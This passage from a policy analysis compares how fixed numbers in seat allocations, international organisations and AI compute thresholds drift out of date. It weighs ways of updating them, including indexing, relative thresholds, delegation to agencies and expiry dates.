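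Every member has a seat on WAICO's Council. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the Council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend, which would be 26 if there were 38 members, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. If only three countries had ratified, two could meet and decide for the whole organisation.

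Each WAICO member, including China and Dominica, would have one vote regardless of its population or AI industry. The August membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes 13 African states among 37 members. If every member attended, a two-thirds majority would require 25 votes, so the African states could block a decision by voting together against it.

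However, formal equality may matter less than money and expertise. Members' dues will follow a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and the Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. China hosts the organisation and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, asks whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Several major AI countries, including the United States, Japan, India and the United Kingdom, are not members, so equal votes inside WAICO don't make it globally representative.

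### Nuclear technology and industrial importance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, reserves some of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors for technically advanced countries. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the board adds that region's most advanced country. This usually produces 13 designated members, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms.

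The IAEA's statute doesn't define "most advanced", so the board can take politics into account. In 1977 it gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa mined uranium and was developing its own enrichment process. South Africa got the seat back after apartheid ended. Otherwise the list of designated members has changed little, partly because the countries already on the board decide who is advanced enough to stay.

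The number of places for the most advanced countries grew from five in 1957 to nine in 1973 and ten in 1989. The last increase made room for China, which had joined in 1984. The original statute also named Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal as uranium producers that would share two places. Belgium was included because of mines in its colony, the Congo. The Congo became independent in 1960, but the four names stayed in the statute until 1973.

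The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, has a similar rule. Its Governing Body has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. Ten of the government seats belong to states "of chief industrial importance", and elections every three years fill the other 18. The Governing Body decides which states qualify after an impartial committee considers the question, and a country can appeal the decision to the ILO's annual conference.

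India was left off the ILO's first list in 1919 but protested and won a place in 1922. When the United States and the Soviet Union joined in 1934, they replaced Belgium and Canada. The ten countries now on the list are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they have kept their places for decades. South Korea isn't on it, although it now manufactures more than France, Italy or the United Kingdom. The list can in principle be updated as countries' industries grow or shrink, but removing a country means telling its government that the country is no longer important.

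### Why amendments wait for ratification

The board can change which members count as advanced or important on its own, but changing the number of seats or abolishing the reserved ones usually requires a treaty amendment, which a large share of the member states must ratify.

| Organisation | Amendment adopted | Main change | Consent needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 1963 | From six elected members to ten | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council | In force in 1965 |
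| ILO | 1986 | From 28 government seats to 56, none of them reserved for industrial states | Two-thirds of members, including five of the ten chief industrial states | Still waiting |
| IAEA | 1999 | From 35 board members to 43 | Two-thirds of members, and a 90% vote on which region each country belongs to | Still waiting |
| International Monetary Fund | 2010 | More votes for emerging economies | Three-fifths of members, with 85% of the votes | In force in 2016 |

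The ILO amendment would make the ten industrial states stand for election like other members, but it can't take effect unless at least five of the ten ratify it. By 2024, roughly two-thirds of all members had ratified it, including only two of the ten, India and Italy. The other eight could keep their guaranteed seats without a vote by not ratifying.

The IAEA amendment threatens the leading states much less, since it would raise the number of designated places to 18, but it has only around 65 of the roughly 120 ratifications it needs. Most governments would gain little from an occasional extra chance of election, so they have no reason to give it parliamentary time. The number of ratifications required has also risen by more than thirty since 1999, because the amendment needs two-thirds of members and the agency has grown from about 130 members to about 180.

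The regional vote is a further obstacle. The amendment requires every country to belong to one of the eight regions. Israel's natural place is the Middle East and South Asia group, but Arab states have long opposed its inclusion there. Even if two-thirds of the members had ratified the amendment, a little more than 10% of those voting could reject the complete list of regional assignments.

An organisation can sometimes reduce the damage from slow ratification by letting an amendment apply only to the countries that accept it. In 2023 Côte d'Ivoire followed the amended version of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, while neighbouring Ghana still followed the old one, as Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) shows. This is workable, if untidy, for trade rules, but it can't work for seats because a board can't have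 35 members for some countries and 43 for others.

Ratification can succeed even when powerful states don't support a change at first. When the General Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Security Council, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All four ratified the change within two years. Dozens of newly independent states wanted better representation, and the permanent members could satisfy them without giving up their own seats or vetoes.

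The permanent seats on the UN Security Council are the extreme case of a fixed list. The UN Charter names the five states that hold them, and removing one would require that state to ratify the change. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics. The General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991, so the holders changed without an amendment. But no country has been added to the five since 1945.

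### The IMF's quota formula

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has a formula for measuring each member's weight in the world economy. Every member has a *quota*, which determines how much it pays in and most of its voting power. Since 2008 the formula has been

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

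Each term in the brackets is the country's share of the world total. GDP combines output at market exchange rates with output adjusted for local prices. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much the country's foreign income and capital flows fluctuate. Reserves are the country's holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The exponent helps small countries slightly, because a country that scores ten times as high as another gets a calculated share only about 8.9 times as large (10^0.95). The IMF then scales the results to add up to 100%.

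The IMF's quota formula only guides governments when they review quotas, normally every five years, whereas the American formula for House seats takes effect automatically. Any change to IMF quotas needs 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block a change alone. China has 6.4% of quotas, about half of what the formula would give it.

In 2010, the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies, which would make China the third-largest member. They hoped to finish by October 2012. The US administration supported the reform, but Congress didn't approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the next month. By then, the economic data behind the agreement were more than five years old.

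The next review ended in 2020 without any increase. The one after that, in December 2023, raised every quota by 50%, which left the shares unchanged. Governments again postponed the divisive question of how to change the shares, asking for proposals by June 2025. Even the equal increase needed further consent from members, and the IMF had to extend the deadline for giving it.

Basic votes give small countries some protection from the formula. They make up about 5.5% of all votes, and the IMF divides them equally among its members. Before a 2008 reform set this percentage, each member had a fixed number of basic votes, and their share of the total fell to about 2% as quotas grew. Setting a percentage stopped the decline, but it required an amendment.

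### An IAEA for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" that would inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. More recently, Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and an open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to support it. The OpenAI essay didn't say how countries would share seats, but the IAEA's rule would be easy to adapt to give seats to the ten countries "most advanced in AI".

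The United States and China would clearly qualify, but the last few places would depend on the measure. The United Arab Emirates would do well on data centres, partly because American companies are helping to build a huge campus in Abu Dhabi. The United Kingdom would do better on research, but Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American owner, so governments would also have to agree on which country to credit for it. If the outgoing board made these decisions, as at the IAEA, the countries already on it would have an advantage in every close case.

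Allocating seats by computing power would avoid some of these judgments but would leave few seats for countries other than the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of large AI systems, and China about 15%. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's capacity, so these shares are rough. The table divides twenty seats on that basis. The first forecast assumes that computing power grows fivefold a year in China and fourfold everywhere else. The second assumes that it grows fourfold a year in China and the United States and fivefold everywhere else.

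| | Seats in March 2025 | Three years later, if China grows faster | Three years later, if other countries grow faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| China | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| All other countries | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A modest difference in growth gives China two more seats within three years. Even so, about 190 countries would share two or three seats and would have little reason to accept the organisation's decisions. The measure would also reward countries for building more data centres, an odd incentive for an organisation that may be meant to slow AI development.

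Seats could instead go to countries whose developers have trained a frontier model. If the test were a fixed 10^25 FLOP, a country could qualify by paying for a training run that large, even if the resulting model were poor. Renting the chips for such a run costs roughly $14 million. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, that will fall to about $4 million in three years, which almost any government could pay.

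A relative threshold would have the opposite effect. A tenth of the largest run on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $64 million at the same price. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a run at that threshold would cost around $1.8 billion three years later, even with cheaper chips. More countries would probably lose seats than gain them. A relative threshold would track technical leadership much better than a fixed one, but a government that expected to lose its seat might refuse inspections or leave the body.

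### Equal votes or votes by capability

One argument for equal representation is that AI affects countries that have no part in developing it. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could spread anywhere, and people in poorer countries may lose work to systems built by foreign companies. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua. Equal votes also require no measurement, so they can't go out of date as AI advances, and countries can't gain extra votes by building data centres.

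A majority of states can't make the leading developers' governments obey. The UN panel can publish its reports despite American objections because it only gives advice. An agency that had to inspect American data centres would need American consent, even if a majority of states voted for the inspections. Most other countries could agree to an AI rule without changing anything their own companies do, so they would give up little by voting for it.

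Weighting votes by capability brings in the governments that would have to carry out the decisions, but it gives the most control to the countries whose companies most need supervision. Those governments may want to protect an industry that provides tax revenue and military advantage. They could also use safety rules to keep other countries from catching up, which is a long-standing complaint about nuclear controls. The case for weighting is therefore strongest where a decision depends on the leading states' cooperation. It is weak for a scientific panel, which needs expertise from many places and would gain little from extra seats for the United States.

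For binding decisions, an organisation could require two majorities. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, uses this method when it can't reach consensus. A decision needs the support of 60% of its member countries, and those countries must also have provided 60% of the money. An AI agency could use shares of computing power instead of financial contributions. Poorer countries could then stop the leading states from imposing rules, and no rule could pass without support from countries that hold most of the computing power.

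On the March 2025 figures, however, the United States would have enough computing power to block any decision on its own, and China would not. China would be unlikely to join on those terms. The agency could give both countries a veto by name, but that list, like the Security Council's, would be out of date as soon as a third country caught up. It could instead give a veto to any country with at least 10% of the world's AI computing power. Only the United States and China would have qualified in March 2025, and the list could change without an amendment. The agency would need its own inspectors to measure computing power, because a government just below 10% would have an incentive to exaggerate.

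## What the cases share, where they differ, and which update rules work

The table covers rules about seats, languages, computers, banks and AI models. In most rows, the old number applies until people agree on a new one.

| Rule | Peg | Drift in the facts | Who can change it | Who gains from delay | Fallback | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | Seats and offices per sect | Christian share of nationals nearly halved, 1932–2018 | Parliament | Christian parties, established sect leaders | Old shares | One new ratio, in 1989, to end a civil war |
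| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Offices per people, 1991 census | War moved much of the population in four years | Parliament, with a veto for each people; High Representative | Parties of the three peoples | Old list and census | An outsider changed part of it in 2022 |
| Belgium | Language status of communes | Towards French around Brussels, over 17 years | Automatic after each count, then parliament | Dutch speakers near Brussels | Old status | Parliament ended the count and fixed the border |
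| South Tyrol | Posts per language group | About one point in 13 years | Repeated count | Hardly anyone | Last count | Small, regular updates |
| North Macedonia | Rights above a 20% share | Unclear, since totals differ over people abroad | New census | Whoever fears the count | 2002 figures | One abandoned census, one disputed |
| India | Seats per state | Towards the north, over 50 years | Two-thirds of parliament and half the states | Southern states | Redistribution once the freeze ends | Votes to extend the freeze in 2001 and 2026 |
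| US House | Seats per state | Towards fast-growing states, over decades | Congress | Slow-growing states | Old seats until 1929, a formula since | No update in the 1920s, one after every census since |
| Tennessee | Districts of 1901 | Towards cities, over 60 years | State legislature | Rural legislators | Old districts | Federal courts forced a change |
| Computer exports | Processing speed | Limit doubled about every 15 months | President, but Congress had set the unit | Supporters of strict controls | Old limit | Frequent increases, soon out of date |
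| AI chip exports | Processing score | Redesigned chips within months | Commerce Department | Makers of chips just under the line | Old score | Repeated changes in both directions |
| Large US banks | $50 billion in assets | Inflation of about 16% in eight years | Congress | Depositors and taxpayers | Old line | Fivefold increase after lobbying |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Largest models grow 4- to 5-fold a year; compute per ability falls about 3-fold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Commission, which avoids a political fight | Old threshold | No change since 2024 |
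| US state AI laws | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | As in the EU | Each legislature | Developers with big models and few sales | Old numbers | First review due in January 2027 |
| AI company tiers | Dangerous abilities | Months | The company | People who want strict safeguards | Existing tier | Some changes just before a tier would bind |
| ILO, IAEA and IMF | Reserved seats, voting shares | Towards emerging economies, over decades | Large majorities of member states | States with old seats or votes | Old shares | Two amendments still waiting, one over three years late |
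| UN scientific panel on AI | Two members per nationality | Too early to tell | General Assembly | Countries with few AI researchers | Existing limit | First terms run until 2029 |

Whether a threshold was updated depended little on how fast it drifted and more on whether the people who wanted a change could get past those who could block it. Congress multiplied the bank threshold by five when it had barely gone out of date, while Lebanon's ratio stayed badly outdated for decades.

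### Why legislators let rules drift, and why they sometimes delegate

Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A legislature passes laws and an agency carries them out, over two periods. A new law needs the consent of two legislators with different aims, L and R. Between the periods the world changes, so the same policy has a different effect:

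outcome = policy + change in the world

Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the one they want. One miss of 2 therefore produces a loss of 4, while two misses of 1 produce a total loss of 2, so every legislator dislikes large swings.

The following numbers come from an example in an earlier draft, Callander and Krehbiel (2012). Suppose the scale measures how strictly a government regulates AI. L wants 0, R wants 2, and the existing law sets policy at 1.5. The change in the world will be +0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability.

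| | L's expected loss over both periods | R's expected loss over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| The law stays at 1.5 and nobody adjusts it | 2.25 + ½ × (4 + 1) = 4.75 | 0.25 + ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.75 |
| An agency adjusts policy to keep the outcome at 1.5 | 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

Both legislators do better if somebody corrects for the change, but they can't rely on each other to do it. If the change is +0.5, the outcome becomes 2, which is exactly what R wants, so R blocks the correction. If it is −0.5, L blocks the correction for the same reason.

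An agency solves the problem because it can act without a new law. The legislators also can't easily take its power back, because both would have to agree and one of them will always prefer what the agency is doing. In this example, L and R would both accept any agency with a target between 1.39 and 1.54, not just one that aims for exactly 1.5. Without drift, they would have no reason to delegate.

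Even so, legislators may limit the agency. Suppose the majority writes the bill and wants an outcome below 1. It can cap the agency's policy at about 1.63 and still get R's vote. If the change is then −0.5, an agency with a target of 1.5 would need to set policy at 2, but the cap holds it to 1.63, and the outcome drops to 1.13. That is closer to what the majority wants, but the cap makes outcomes less stable. Congress limited the president in a similar way on computer exports, by allowing increases but prescribing the unit and a waiting period.

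The assumption that change is equally likely in either direction matters a lot. Suppose everyone knows that the change will be +0.5. R loses 0.25 if nobody adjusts the law but 0.5 if an agency keeps the outcome at 1.5, so R refuses to delegate to that agency. R would accept an agency with a target of at least 1.65, but that target gives up part of the original bargain. Lebanon and India were closer to this case, because everybody could see which side population growth favoured. The case also fits people in the compute debate who want strict rules. They gain as more models cross a fixed threshold, so they have little reason to support an agency that would keep raising it.

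The model also assumes that the agency acts whenever the outcome moves away from its target. The European Commission already has the power to change its compute threshold but hasn't used it. An agency with delegated power can change a threshold without a new law, but it may still prefer to avoid an argument over the change.

A newer paper, *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025), models changes that make a law worse for everyone. It shows that a government can use the need for an update to demand other things it wants, while the opposition can block the update because voters will blame the government. In the paper's example, Republican senators negotiated a 2024 American border bill and won large concessions, but their party blocked it after Donald Trump argued that passing it would help President Biden's campaign. An update can therefore fail even when nobody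 likes the old rule. The outcome also depends on who controls the proposal. Lebanon's speaker, for example, let deputies vote only on a two-year delay to elections.

### Fixed and flexible shares in 138 countries

Lebanon and Bosnia can't show whether fixed shares generally do harm, because both countries had many other problems. Juon and Bochsler, in *The two faces of power-sharing*, compared 138 multi-ethnic countries between 1945 and 2016. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on corporate power-sharing, which names the groups that share power, and on liberal power-sharing, which allocates power by votes. Bosnia scores 0.93 on the corporate scale and 0.14 on the liberal one.

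They then compared each country with itself over time, controlling for income, past wars, peacekeeping missions and democracy in neighbouring countries. A 0.1 increase in the liberal score was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in a measure of free and fair elections, which also runs from 0 to 1. The same increase in the corporate score was associated with a fall of about 0.03. On a second measure of democracy, the liberal effect was 0.08 and the corporate effect was close to zero.

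A country might choose fixed shares because its groups distrust each other, and that distrust could also hold back democracy. Juon and Bochsler tried to deal with this in several ways, for example by looking only at the part of power-sharing that seemed to come from foreign mediators and neighbouring countries. The difference between the two types remained, but corporate power-sharing did not always appear harmful, and in one test its effect became positive. The evidence that flexible shares help democracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that fixed shares damage it. The study also did not measure how outdated each country's shares were, and its corporate score includes group vetoes as well as quotas.

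The results for peace are different. Juon (2020), in *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity*, found that corporate power-sharing reduced grievances and the risk of conflict among the groups it included but provoked a backlash from others. Liberal power-sharing had no strong effect on grievances or the risk of conflict. Juon found only limited support for the expectation that fixed arrangements would cause more conflict in the long run. That counts against Salamey's view that Lebanon's fixed shares were the root cause of its repeated fighting.

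Using fixed categories can still make them harder to remove. Juon (2025), in *The long-term consequences of power-sharing for ethnic salience*, used surveys of more than 900,000 people in 132 countries. Long experience of sharing power made ethnic identity less important to people, probably because it reduced inequality between groups, but long exposure to rules that treated ethnic groups differently made it more important. A country could benefit from sharing power while its list of groups became more entrenched.

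There is less research on whether population change itself leads to war. Toft (2007), in *Population Shifts and Civil War*, concluded that perceptions of who holds power matter more than the actual change. If so, a government gains little by hiding a census once everybody believes the balance has shifted.

### Does American rulemaking ossify?

US agencies normally change a rule by publishing a draft, inviting comments and responding to them. Many legal scholars argue that this procedure, together with White House review and lawsuits, has become so burdensome that agencies struggle to make or revise rules. If they are right, letting an agency set a threshold won't keep it current.

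Most of the statistical tests found less delay than the theory predicts. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 environmental rules, which found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. It found that agencies issued many rules fairly quickly and that procedural requirements seemed to speed them up, although this effect could fade or reverse for long-pending proposals. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covered 1950 to 1990 and also found only weak evidence of a serious problem.

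Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected to their data, their choice of years and the lack of a standard for what counts as slow. He suggested using the deadlines Congress sets, which agencies rarely meet, as the standard. These deadlines are a fair test of whether agencies do what legislators ask, but a missed deadline can also mean that Congress asked for too much or provided too few staff.

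Both sides study rules that agencies worked on or were ordered to write, so their figures on the speed of rulemaking leave out thresholds that nobody tries to revise. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,441 law-like regulations from federal agencies in 2025, so the system can still produce rules. But an agency can still forget a threshold, as the Commerce Department did with its 500-MTOPS figure.

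The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the courts' forty-year practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they apply (Revesz, 2025, *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*). An agency with an explicit power to amend a number should still be fairly safe, but one that tries to change a rule's reach by reinterpreting a term such as "gross revenues" now runs a bigger risk of losing in court.

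### How well each update rule works

*Indexing* suits a number that goes out of date for one measurable reason. American deposit insurance thresholds now follow consumer prices, and a formula reallocates House seats after each census. Neither update needs a new vote, so anyone who wants to influence the result has to influence the formula or the count, as President Trump tried to do in 2020 by leaving some immigrants out of the count. AI has no equivalent of a consumer price index. Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so a threshold indexed to that figure could fall by a factor of anywhere from 4 to 2,500 over two years.

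Relative thresholds avoid this problem by moving with the largest model, but a developer can shift them by revealing or hiding a training run. Such thresholds have hardly been tested in AI regulation. The American rule on exporting model weights exempted models weaker than the best model with published weights, but the government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. The IMF's experience is more encouraging. It fixed members' basic votes at a percentage of total votes, which stopped their share from declining.

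Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more elaborate version for models that AI companies use internally. It multiplies a model's effective training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. Both scores are relative to the leading system. A model with 10^26 FLOP and scores of 0.5 and 0.4 has an adjusted total of 2 × 10^25. If a competitor then builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first score drops to 0.25 and the total to 10^25, although the model is no less dangerous. The proposal partly makes up for this by tightening safeguards across the industry whenever abilities are advancing unusually fast, as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom. But the companies would supply many of the figures, so they could delay a tightening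 by reporting late.

Scheduled reviews guarantee that somebody looks at the number, but not that anything changes. The IMF's reviews of 2020 and 2023 both left members' shares unchanged. The Joint Research Centre's study warns that companies can also save up announcements for the weeks before a review. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared four AI frameworks and found that none specifies what information should lead to a change. They don't necessarily see this as a defect, because nobody can list every development in advance. Such information is easier to specify when the review covers a single number. For example, the law could require the regulator to raise the threshold, or publish its reasons for not doing so, once more than twenty developers exceed it.

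Delegating the decision to officials is the fastest method that still allows judgement, but it also leaves lobbyists with fewer people to persuade. The United States loosened its chip limits in 2026 after Nvidia campaigned for access to China, and the Federal Reserve chose lighter rules for mid-size banks in 2019 than the law required. Mehta notes that the American process for designating systemically important financial firms became stricter in 2023, and that officials proposed partly reversing this in 2026. He proposes publishing an index of AI progress and requiring officials to respond to it publicly, while leaving them free to depart from it. This would make inaction and favouritism easier to see.

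Independent experts have updated figures when politicians could not agree to. In India, an expert commission updated the population figures used to share tax revenue while parliament kept the old ones for allocating seats, though money may have been easier to discuss. Experts who represent rival sides can also deadlock, as Belgium's language census commission did in 1960. Whoever appoints the experts can also influence them, and the European Commission picks the scientists who are supposed to alert its own AI Office. There are also few AI experts to choose from, and many of them work for the companies concerned.

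When a threshold has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to make the case, rather than those who want to change it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) proposes that documents governing AI systems state when they expire, which events would end them sooner, and who must renew them. The idea comes from aviation, where a company that uses a certified software tool in a new setting has to show that the approval still holds. Zietsman focuses mainly on instructions to AI systems and company policies, and is promoting his own framework, so this is a suggestion without much evidence behind it. A law could adopt it by having a threshold expire after two years, or once fifty models exceed it.

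What happens after a rule expires then matters more than when it expires. If the whole rule lapses, companies that dislike it only have to prevent an agreement. If a formula replaces it, both sides have a reason to negotiate, as India's parties did in 2026, though the result was another extension.

Courts work best when they can check compliance by doing arithmetic or looking at a deadline. American judges could compare the populations of Tennessee's districts, and in 2015 a European court could see that the Commission had missed its deadline for regulating hormone-disrupting chemicals. The EU's duty to update the compute threshold "when necessary" is much harder for judges to check. Lobbyists have little access to courts, but politicians can weaken them by leaving seats empty. North Macedonia's Constitutional Court has been unable to decide a language case partly because of vacancies.

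### How far the comparison with AI holds

Mehta has already applied lessons from banking to AI, Zietsman from aviation, and Kolt and colleagues from public health and climate policy. Those are technical fields, whereas censuses and reserved seats are about who governs, so some of the lessons don't carry over.

AI compute changes much faster than Lebanon's population did. The Christian share of Lebanon's nationals, including those abroad, fell by a factor of 1.9 over 86 years. The compute used for the largest AI models, growing 4.5-fold a year, changes by that factor in about five months. A census every ten years would have corrected Lebanon's shares by roughly 8% at a time. To adjust a compute threshold in equally small steps, a regulator would have to act every eighteen days. No legislature can vote that often, so a vote after each count is a poor rule for compute, though a reasonable one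 for seats.

Communities also have a claim to representation that AI models lack. When a census moves seats, some citizens lose influence over the laws they live under, which can justify a veto or a guaranteed minimum number of seats. A developer covered by a compute threshold has to pay for tests and paperwork. It can fairly ask for notice and consistent treatment when the threshold changes, but it has no comparable claim to block the change.

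The political pressure is often reversed as well. People who hold seats under an old census resist an update, while companies caught by an old, low threshold ask for one. An AI threshold is therefore more likely than a seat quota to move, and the main danger is that it moves too far. Specific companies would save money if it were raised, so they have a reason to push for that. Few people would campaign to lower it as training becomes more efficient, even though that would protect the general public. The bank threshold is a better guide here than Lebanon, because inflation justified a small increase and the banks got a very large one. Seats in international AI bodies are the exception, because governments that hold them would resist updates much as other incumbents do.

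The fallback matters for AI thresholds too, because its effect isn't specific to apportionment. Congress redistributed seats reliably once its inaction triggered a formula instead of leaving the old map in place. Settling the counting rules early also matters in both cases. If regulators wait until a particular company's model depends on the answer, they will face disputes over synthetic data and merged models like the census disputes over citizens abroad.

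The ways of distorting a count are also similar. In *The State of the Field*, Toft lists three: changing the size of a group, leaving a group out or merging it with another, and withholding the results. Stalin's government did all three, for example by counting several small nationalities as Georgians and withholding census results that would have revealed the scale of a famine. An AI developer could understate its compute, treat one large model as several smaller ones, or keep a training run secret. In both settings, whoever gains from the result should not control the measurement.

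### The case for leaving a number alone

A company planning a training run needs to know which rules will apply when the run ends. If regulators can change the threshold at any time, the company may commit its hardware under one set of duties and release the model under another. Constant revision is harder on small companies than on large ones, which can hire people to follow every consultation.

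Fixed numbers also spare people repeated bargaining. Belgium's language count turned every census into a political campaign, and ending it brought some relief even though the border was unfair to many residents. Juon's finding that corporate guarantees reduce conflict among the groups they cover is consistent with this, since a community that knows its seats are safe has less to fear from the next election.

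A number in a statute is also harder to change quietly. Raising the bank threshold took a recorded vote in Congress, so voters could see who supported the increase.

But keeping a threshold fixed protects companies only from unexpected changes to the law's text. As training runs grow, a developer that had counted on staying outside the EU's stricter rules can become subject to them even though the law hasn't changed.

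Legislators could get much of the predictability of a fixed threshold by setting a schedule of increases instead of a single value. A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and doubles every six months would reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. Developers could look up the figure for any future date, and nobody could shift it by timing an announcement. The schedule would suit only a regulator that wants to follow the frontier. It would overshoot if the largest models stopped growing, so it should run for two or three years at most before somebody has to set a new one.
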